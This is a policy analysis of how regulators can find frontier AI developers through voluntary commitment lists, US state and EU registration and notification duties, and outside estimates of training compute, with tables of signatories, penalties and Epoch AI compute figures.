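Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest American accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, promising internal controls on their models, outside audits and review by a board committee. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies largely recruited one another. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a draft and Nvidia's Jensen Huang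 helped gather support among the guests at a White House lunch. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies didn't sign.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors may eventually become a useful source for a regulator, but none of the published deadlines requires a company to tell the government what it is training.

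In December 2024, the China AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the guidance of the industry ministry, announced the first 17 signatories to its safety commitments, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. Companies that sign its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) agree to set up safety teams, test models before release and explain the models' capabilities and limitations. The commitments don't include reporting training compute. They cover AI in general, which helps explain why the signatories also include Megvii, known for face recognition, and the security software company 360.

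A Chinese company may find this kind of commitment hard to refuse, even though it is voluntary. Singer notes that the alliance's earlier work on self-discipline laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects the new commitments to lead to rules as well has good reason to join early.

### Who is on which list

The table shows selected developers. A dash means the company is not on the published list, and the EU column shows each company's status in September 2026.

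| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024–25 | EU code | US testing agreement | White House accord 2026 | Chinese commitments | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | 5 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | 4 |
| xAI | – | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | Yes | – | 4, one in part |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | Not as of June 2026 | Yes | – | 3 |
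| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | 3 |
| Amazon, Cohere, IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | 3 |
| Mistral AI | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | 2 |
| Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | 2 |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | 1 |
| G42, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | 1 |
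| Apple, Stability AI | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Moonshot AI, StepFun, Safe Superintelligence | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

No company is on all six lists. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on every list except the Chinese one, but any official could have named those three already. The lists are more useful for finding less well-known developers, such as Naver in South Korea or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which an American regulator might not have thought to contact.

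Moonshot AI is the most serious omission. In January 2025, Singer described it as a Chinese start-up whose openly released reasoning model competed with OpenAI's o1. It wasn't among the alliance's first 17 signatories, although it may have joined since. StepFun, another Chinese developer of large models, is also missing, as is Safe Superintelligence, an American company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence set out to build superintelligence without selling products along the way, so it has had little commercial reason to seek a government's endorsement.

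A regulator also has to match the names on the lists to companies. The Chinese list uses registered names, so ByteDance appears as Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, its cloud business, and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu Technology. The English translation renders DeepSeek as "DeepQuest". Some reports of the 2026 accord name xAI, while others name its parent company, SpaceX. Registered names are awkward to search for, but a regulator needs them to serve a notice. Even with the registered name, the company that signed may not be the one that trains the models.

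### What the signatures are worth

With this method, one official could assemble the table in a day or two and use each signature to identify a likely contact. But the table is a poor list of frontier developers, because probably only six or seven of the 21 companies on the EU roster train models large enough to need close attention. The others include Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, and ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work.

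The omissions are harder to correct because they depend on how each list was made. Governments choose whom to invite, so invitation lists mostly contain companies that officials already know. An open list like the EU's can attract companies that officials didn't know, but it appeals most to those that want to sell in Europe and can use the signature to reassure customers. Industry bodies mainly reach companies that they or their members deal with. A developer that trains a large model for its own use, or for a single government customer, gains little from signing.

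Companies that sign also tend to have staff who deal with governments and a safety team that can carry out the commitments, so they are likely to be larger and better known than the developers a regulator is missing. Adding more lists of signatories doesn't remove this bias, because the same companies keep signing. All six signatories of the 2026 accord were already on the Seoul list.

Political pressure can persuade some reluctant companies to sign, and even a refusal can help a regulator identify a company. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the EU code, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports, and the announcement made Meta hard to overlook. The European Commission also warns companies outside the code that they may receive more requests for information. A regulator should therefore record every company that a government approached,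 including those that did not sign. For the 2026 accord, this would add back Microsoft and Amazon, which attended the lunch but did not sign.

Some of the lists are also better evidence than others that a company trains frontier models. Testing agreements are the best evidence, because the company has to hand over a model and CAISI has little reason to spend scarce staff time on a weak one. The EU code is the next best, at least where the signatory has filled in the documentation form. Signing the White House, Seoul or Chinese commitments shows mainly that a company wanted to be seen to take part, or felt that it had to. None of the six lists identifies the data centers where signatories train their models.

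So the 53 names are most useful as a mailing list. A regulator could add the companies that declined invitations and the three developers in the table's last row, then ask every company which legal entity directs its training, how much compute its largest model has used, and in whose data centers it trained that model. Companies with testing agreements would probably answer first, since they already deal with the government. If one of the others didn't reply, the regulator wouldn't know whether it had something to hide or had just ignored a letter it had no duty to answer.

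## Requiring developers to register or notify

If a law requires a company to file, the regulator can penalize it for not filing without showing that any of its models is dangerous. The EU has required developers to notify it of their largest models since August 2025. New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to file a statement starting January 1, 2027. California has no register and the federal one is still a proposal, so as of early December 2026 no American register of frontier developers is operating.

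| Law | What triggers the filing | When it is due | What the developer files | Who sees it | Penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | A large frontier developer has a frontier model in the state | January 1, 2027, then every two years or after a material change | Names, addresses, owners, three contacts | A state office, which publishes a list of filers | $1,000 a day plus unpaid assessments |
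| Illinois | A large frontier developer has a frontier model in the state | January 1, 2027, then every year or after certain changes | Corporate identity, Illinois locations, certain owners, contacts | A state agency | $1,000 a day plus unpaid assessments |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A company becomes a large frontier developer | One year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later | A registration | A Commerce Department official, who keeps a public registry | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
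| California | No duty to register | – | Risk summaries and incident reports only | The Office of Emergency Services | None for registration; up to $1 million per violation of other duties |
| EU | A model passes 10^25 FLOP, or its provider learns that it will | Within two weeks | Evidence that the model meets the criterion, with any arguments against classifying it | The Commission, which must publish a list of models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

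### Company registers in the United States

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). They must also pay their share of the cost of the office within the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the law.

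The statement must give every name under which the company does business, its main address and the address of each office in New York. It must also name a first, second and third contact for government inquiries. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50% or more. American securities rules already make large shareholders of listed companies disclose their stakes, which helps explain the difference. The ownership details should help the office work out whose revenue counts toward the size test.

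None of these items concerns models, compute or data centers. A developer could start a training run ten times the size of its last one and have no reason to update its statement. But the law also says that the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which seems to let officials add questions without going back to the legislature. The form would be far more useful if they added two questions, asking how much compute the developer's largest model used and which data centers it was trained in.

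The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts. The list will omit any developer that should have filed but did not.

Illinois has a very similar rule. Developers send their statement to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They must renew it every year, according to Clark Hill's *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026). Neither law firm mentions a public list. Large developers must also send the agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, which is more often than New York's disclosure form requires them to report. From 2028 they must send it redacted audit reports too.

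The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a national public registry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Developers in the lowest tier would only have to publish a transparency report when they deployed a new model, so a small developer could train a model and use it internally without registering or publishing a report.

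California's SB 53 does not require developers to register. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Officials could compile an informal list of the companies that submit summaries, but they could infer little from a company's absence, since it might have made no assessment.

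### Model notifications in the EU

In the EU, the duty to notify depends on the model rather than the company. Article 52 of the AI Act, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces with its recitals, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's criterion for systemic risk is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". In practice, the criterion is usually the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

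Requiring notice once a developer foresees crossing the threshold, not only once it has crossed it, makes a big difference on a large cluster. Running at one third of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s pass 10^25 FLOP in less than two days. A developer that waited until then and took its full two weeks would notify the Commission when the run had used about nine times the threshold. The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total before they start a large pre-training run (the first and usually longest stage of training), so the notice should arrive around the time the run begins. Early notice matters most for open-weight models, because officials have little control over a model once anyone can download it.

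A notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the criterion. According to *EU AI Act*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Commission's guidelines also ask providers for actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises them to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and expected use of tools. The items Quinn Emanuel quotes do not include the data center where the model trains.

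A provider can use the notification to argue against the classification. The extra duties apply while the European Commission considers the argument. The Commission says that if it accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision, and if not, they count from when the model met the threshold. Even if the challenge succeeds, officials have learned about the model and its provider, which helps anyone compiling a list.

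If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel of 60 independent experts had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. After such a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. More detailed rules on the criteria for designation may be delayed. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document moved them down the Commission's list of work for the year.

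The final paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission does not appear to have published a list, and the Act sets no date for the first one. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives providers an email address for notifications, but neither that page, the Commission's answers to common questions, nor the press release announcing the start of enforcement contains a list or a count of notifications. The Commission also does not say how many providers its AI Office heard from during the first year.

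A complete list would probably be long. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission is reviewing the threshold. Some current products may not have to appear on the list yet, because the 2027 deadline for older models can also cover their later versions. The Commission treats everything a provider builds from the same large pre-training run as one model, so the 2027 deadline can apply even to a product released in late 2026 under a new name. Outsiders often can't tell when it does, because developers rarely say which pre-training run a product comes from.

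The AI Office has begun to use its own working list of providers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, so officials must already have sorted the recipients into two groups.

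The Commission can send these requests to a company that has filed nothing. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation. Refusing to answer, or answering inaccurately, can itself lead to a fine, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The requests are a much better tool than the voluntary mailing list, but the Commission still has to identify a company before it can send one.

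### What a missing filing costs

New York's fine of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year. Every company the duty covers has more than $500 million in revenue, so a full year of noncompliance would cost even the smallest less than 0.1% of its revenue. The imaginary established lab, with revenue of $30 billion a year, takes in $365,000 in under seven minutes. The office must also give notice and hold a hearing before it can impose the fine. The New York State Senate text applies the penalty to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term that section 1428 uses nowhere else, so a company's lawyers might contest it.

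The office can also collect the assessments that a company should have paid if it had filed, and the company remains liable for other violations of the law. The assessments may be the more useful part of the penalty. Filers pay the office's costs in proportional shares, so each company that fails to file raises the bill for the rest. If the office cost $6 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $1.2 million. A sixth filer would save each of them $200,000. These savings give competitors, who know a good deal about one another's training runs, a modest reason to tell the office which companies have not filed.

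Illinois has the same daily fine. Its attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a large developer fails to submit required disclosures, which may include the registration statement. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, about as much as New York's fine would reach in two years and nine months.

In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million for companies with up to €500 million in worldwide turnover, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. For the established lab, 3% would be $900 million. For Google's parent, Alphabet, it would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A first late notification is unlikely to draw a fine near the maximum. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions, and it must follow procedural rules that took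 effect on August 10, 2026 before it can impose a fine. Those rules give the company access to the file and a chance to answer preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost a company with many European customers more than the fine.

The deterrent effect of these penalties depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company could save $2 million a year in legal work, audits and fees by staying off a register. If the only risk were New York's daily fine, the company would save money even if it were certain to be caught. With a penalty of $15 million, it would lose money on average once the yearly chance of detection passed about 13%. With a penalty of $365 million, that threshold would be about 0.5%. Companies also worry about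 their reputation and their investors, and most large ones will file because the law requires it. The daily fine matters mainly for the few that wouldn't, and New York's is too low to deter them.

### What self-declaration can catch

Unlike the lists of voluntary signatories, a filing duty can bring in little-known developers that no official has thought of, as long as they intend to obey the law. Each developer's own lawyers check whether it must file, and they know its revenue, parent company and training plans.

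Some evidence on compliance with this kind of duty comes from the EU, which also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. When the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the research group AIAL looked for these summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the group found 39 and believed another 20 models should have had one, not counting models with the 2027 deadline. If this preliminary count is right, about a third of the required summaries were missing a year after the duty began. The figure may overstate the problem for frontier developers, because the duty also covers much smaller models. AIAL also noticed that many more providers had published summaries as enforcement arrived, which suggests that the prospect of being checked leads some companies to file.

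AIAL could do this count because the summaries are public. Nobody outside the Commission can do a similar count for notifications of systemic risk, because the Commission has published neither the notifications nor the list.

A developer may be missing from a register because it has never heard of the law, because it lost count of its compute, or because it is hiding. The regulator cannot tell these cases apart, or distinguish them from a company that isn't covered. One remedy would be to require a short negative declaration each year from any company that had trained a model with, say, more than a third of the threshold compute, or had spent $1 billion on AI. The company would have to state that it was below the threshold and give its highest compute total. To stay hidden, a covered developer would then have to make a false statement or skip a second filing. Companies near the threshold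 would also have to calculate their compute every year. The declaration should catch most honest mistakes, though it would not expose a determined liar.

Employees are the most likely source of information about a developer determined to lie to the regulator. A training run on 100,000 chips involves engineers, finance staff and contractors, and some of them will know roughly how large it is. The European Commission says its AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers. Illinois forbids retaliation against covered employees who report violations of its law, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell staff about their rights.

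An internal reporting channel is of little use when the violation is a failure to register or notify. A company that denies being covered probably won't have set one up, and if it has, the report will go to the managers who decided not to file. An outside channel works better, but the employee still has to know that something is wrong. An engineer may know that a training run used 3 × 10^26 operations but not know that this triggers a legal duty, or whether the company has met it. New York's public list will help because an employee can check whether the company is on it. In the EU, an employee has no way to check whether the company has notified the Commission.

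The regulator also needs staff to follow up on the tips. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They have other work besides reading replies from more than 30 companies and judging contested classifications. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

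A filing duty is useful even against companies that ignore it. Suppose a regulator learns from a cloud provider or an employee that an unlisted company has trained a model well above the threshold. The regulator needs to prove only that the company was covered and did not file. If there were no filing duty, it would have to prove that the company's safety plan or incident reporting fell short, which could take years.

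### Earlier proposals and objections

The idea of a registry is older than any of these laws. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly (2023) proposed requiring companies to register large models with the government. In *AI Model Registries*, Elliot McKernon and colleagues (2024) designed a registry that would record each model's architecture and size and the compute and data used to train it. New York and Illinois chose to register companies instead, which is simpler and needs fewer updates but gives the regulator much less information about what each company is doing.

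McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models, with fines as a second resort. A developer that failed to register would lose sales immediately, before any hearing. For a company that depends on selling access to its models, this is a far stronger threat than a fine of $1,000 a day. The requirement would not affect a developer that keeps its model in-house, and it would be hard to apply to people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The American laws and the bill place no such duty on customers, although careful buyers could consult New York's public list.

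Companies object that the paperwork is a burden. This isn't convincing for New York's form, which someone with the company's records could fill in within a few days, though tracing every past owner of 5% might take longer at a start-up that has had several rounds of investment. The objection has more force in the EU. Quinn Emanuel argues that companies there have to monitor their compute continuously, keep precise records and watch for changes in the Commission's criteria, and that costs rise significantly for providers of models much smaller than the leading ones. The safety duties that follow from classification cost more than counting compute, since a company spending millions on a training run already tracks its chips for budget reasons, and the Commission accepts estimates based on either the hardware or the model's design. The cost of those duties is a good reason to raise the threshold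 at which they apply, but a weak reason to drop the notification, which costs little by itself and helps the regulator see who is approaching the frontier.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern. An EU notification can describe the design and expected performance of a model that competitors don't know exists, months before its release. Publishing even the model's name could reveal a company's plans. A regulator can deal with most of this by keeping the filing confidential and publishing the company's name immediately but the model's name only after release. It would also have to protect the files, because the unreleased plans of every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. Collecting only each developer's name, total compute and training sites, rather than architectures and benchmark forecasts, would leave much less to steal, and the regulator would still know whom to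 question and where to look.

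## Checking the list against outside estimates of training compute

To catch developers that have miscounted their compute or lied about it, a regulator can estimate for itself how much compute was used to train the models it knows about. Researchers already do this from public information. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are harder to get because most leading developers no longer publish them. An outside estimate can therefore show that a model is far above or far below a threshold, but when a model is close to the threshold, the regulator needs the developer's records to determine which side it is on.

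### Two ways to count the operations

The first method is the rule of thumb that developers can apply to their own plans:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training software then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust it, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Many large models use only part of their network for each token, so only the active parameters count. If the developer goes through the data twice, each token counts twice.

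Epoch AI estimated that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the estimate implies that Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The second method uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × training time in seconds

Utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. OpenAI reported in 2020 that training its largest ImageGPT model took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. The chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, so at an assumed utilization of 30% the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has the figures, since the second usually requires a guess about utilization.

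A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. The H100's usual figure of 2 × 10^15 operations per second is for 8-bit numbers, and the chip is only half as fast with 16-bit numbers. An outsider who doesn't know which format the developer used can misestimate training compute by a factor of two.

The outsider also has to know how long the developer used the chips to train this model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. Attributing all of that computing to the released models would overstate their training compute about tenfold.

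### An invented model near the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 4% below the American threshold of 10^26. The developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, which adds 20% to the training compute. The total is now about 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer is covered.

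An outsider might know only that the initial run used 30,000 H100s for 94 days. The second formula also gives 9.6 × 10^25 if the outsider assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, but other reasonable assumptions change the answer.

| Assumption | Initial run (FLOP) | With reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion tokens (correct) | 9.6 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^26 | Only with reinforcement learning |
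| 20 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 80 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 30,000 chips at 30% utilization | 7.2 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 | No |
| 30,000 chips at 50% utilization | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 30,000 chips at 40%, with 8-bit numbers | 1.9 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | Yes |

Both formulas only multiply their inputs, so a twofold error in any input causes a twofold error in the total. Even normal variation in utilization can put this model's total above or below the threshold.

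Reinforcement learning is the hardest part to estimate. Here, adding just 5% would have been enough to cross the threshold, and developers seldom disclose how much they do. Counting chip-hours doesn't help much, because chips are used less efficiently at this stage. Epoch AI, in its analysis of research spending, assumes utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for initial training.

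### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer discloses neither a model's design nor its training hardware, an outsider can estimate training compute from the model's benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute generally score higher. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score. It then takes the median of these estimates across all the benchmarks.

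Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the curve-fitting in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range of errors ran from 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3.1-405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, fairly close to the true figure of 3.8 × 10^25. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold of 10^25.

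The method also gets worse as training becomes more efficient, because the old curve then overestimates a new model's compute. Epoch AI didn't use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. Epoch also doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the extra computation they do when they answer raises their scores. Most leading models now reason this way, so the fallback is least useful for the models a regulator most wants to check.

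### What Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI maintains the main public database of training compute, with more than 3,700 models. It searches the web automatically for new models every week, and its staff add others by hand. Major models should appear within two weeks of release. That is late for a regulator, whose law may apply from the start of training.

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* limits the database to models whose existence is reliably documented, which excludes models that developers keep secret.

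Each estimate in the database is graded by how far it could be from the true value. "Confident" means within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten and "speculative" within a factor of about 30, each with 90% probability. These margins are wide for legal purposes. A confident estimate can show whether a model passed 10^26 only if it is above 3 × 10^26 or below about 3.3 × 10^25. A likely estimate would have to be above 10^27 or below 10^25.

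Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, breaks down as follows.

| Country | Developers (number of models) | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 | 2 |
| China | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 | 0 |
| France | Mistral AI (2) | 2 | 0 |
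| Saudi Arabia | Saudi Aramco (1) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 developers | 33 | 2 |

The two models on the list above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Of the two, only Grok-3 is clearly above it, because Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Grok 4 is also above 10^26 but came out too late for the list.

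At least four of the 33 are open-weight models: Llama 3.1-405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2. None of them comes near 10^26. The list doesn't show which models are open, but the full database, which DataHub copies in *Epoch Data on AI Models*, has a column for this. It also has columns for the cloud provider and data center used in training, which would be very useful to a regulator where Epoch AI has filled them in.

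Epoch AI describes nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and it gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. It included OpenAI's video model Sora, for example, because its results looked better than those of a Meta model just under the threshold and OpenAI had plenty of chips. Six other models have estimates no more than 20% above 10^25, so a small correction could take them off the list.

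Epoch AI's list is most useful to a regulator for adding Saudi Aramco, an oil company that signed none of the six sets of voluntary commitments and that few officials would have thought to ask about frontier AI. Epoch AI can find such companies because it searches test leaderboards and popular downloads as well as the announcements of well-known labs. But it exhaustively reviewed only the companies it knew to have enough hardware, including Google, Meta and ByteDance, and looked at the others more briefly. Its search therefore has some of the same bias toward familiar names as an invitation list.

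A regulator could use these estimates to decide whom to question. Taking a factor of three as the margin of error, it would write to every developer with a model estimated at 3.3 × 10^25 or more. In mid-2025 that would have meant six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the other six could have passed 10^26 since then, and by now it would make sense to write to all twelve. (Inflection is probably a waste of a stamp, since it lost most of its staff in 2024.)

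### Conflicting counts in 2026

The trade site Tech Jacks Solutions published two very different counts of AI models above the EU AI Act's systemic risk threshold and credited both to Epoch AI. In April 2026, *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* gave the number as 12. Twelve days later, *The 44x Problem* put it at more than 30. The second article suggested that developers had released many new models in the meantime or that Epoch AI had changed its method.

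Neither explanation fits, because Epoch AI had already identified 33 such models by mid-2025. Most likely, 12 is the number of developers and someone mistook it for the number of models. The second article also wrongly states that frontier training compute grew about 44-fold every year from 2023 to 2026. In DataHub's copy of the data, that figure is the growth in the median notable model's training compute between 2023 and 2024 alone.

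Even careful counts can differ because people disagree about what a separate model is. Epoch AI lists o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks OpenAI probably built both on an existing model at least as capable as GPT-4o. They might not count separately under the European Commission's rule that everything built from one large pre-training run is one model. Official country totals would need a similar rule. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which covers models above 10^23 FLOP, can count one model for several countries if its authors work in different places. Counting developers avoids most of these problems and gives the number a regulator needs.

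### How the forecasts have done

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast in April 2025 how many models would pass each threshold. The table shows the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of that forecast.

| Threshold and date | Median forecast | Range | Models Epoch AI had identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, end of 2025 | 45 | 32–64 | 33 by mid-2025, with 22 more in doubt |
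| 10^26, end of 2025 | 7 | 3–11 | 3, including Grok 4 |
| 10^25, end of 2026 | 77 | 51–119 | No comparable count |
| 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 | 12–38 | No comparable count |

The forecast for 10^25 looks good so far. About a dozen of the 33 models appeared in the first half of 2025, and if developers kept up that pace, the total reached about 45 by the end of the year, which matches the median forecast. At 10^26, the number of identified models was at the bottom of the forecast range. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models at this level by the start of 2026, which also looks too high. Its scenarios for the start of 2027 range from about 10 to 80 models, so that forecast will be hard to prove wrong.

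One possible reason for the shortfall is that developers found better uses for their chips than ever larger pre-training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies put a lot of compute into experiments and more efficient training methods. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

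The other possibility is that more models did pass 10^26 and outsiders couldn't tell. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but if that estimate is too low by the usual margin of error, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest publicly known run, which is also suspicious. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one in December 2026 would use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4. Restraint may explain some of the gap, but it would be surprising if no company had trained a larger model in 17 months. A regulator shouldn't take a low public count as evidence that few developers are covered.

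### How much developers disclose

The best survey of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study by university researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall comes from new questions and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its main model, but gave no figure in 2025.

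Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Only IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training run. Neither has a model on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, so the figure probably makes no legal difference for the two companies that disclosed it.

The overall scores are a poor guide to whether outsiders can estimate a company's compute. xAI tied for last place with 14 points, yet Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3 are among its most precise, because xAI and Elon Musk often say publicly how many chips the company has. A company could stop making such statements as soon as it decides they create legal risk.

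Released weights give outsiders only part of what they need to estimate training compute. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters exactly, but the files don't show how many tokens the developer trained it on. Wan and colleagues found that three of the most influential open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30 points. The summaries of training data that EU law requires could fill some of the gap, but the only one AIAL could find from a Chinese provider was MiniMax's. AIAL had none from Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model reportedly rivals larger American ones.

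Asking companies directly used to work better. In 2024, the index asked developers to submit reports, and several disclosed their training compute for the first time. In 2025, its researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

### What a regulator can learn from documents

A regulator that can demand documents can replace most of these guesses with records of the token count, number format, chip-hours and amount of reinforcement learning. The European Commission's guidelines accept either formula, as long as the provider judges its estimate accurate to within 30%. An outsider's best estimates may be off by a factor of three.

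The guidelines also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which outsiders usually miss. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A larger model with 200 billion active parameters generated a quarter of those tokens. Generating each token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for prediction, so producing those 10 trillion tokens took another 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total under the EU rules is 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but an outsider who counted only the training run would put the model below it, even with exact figures for its size and data.

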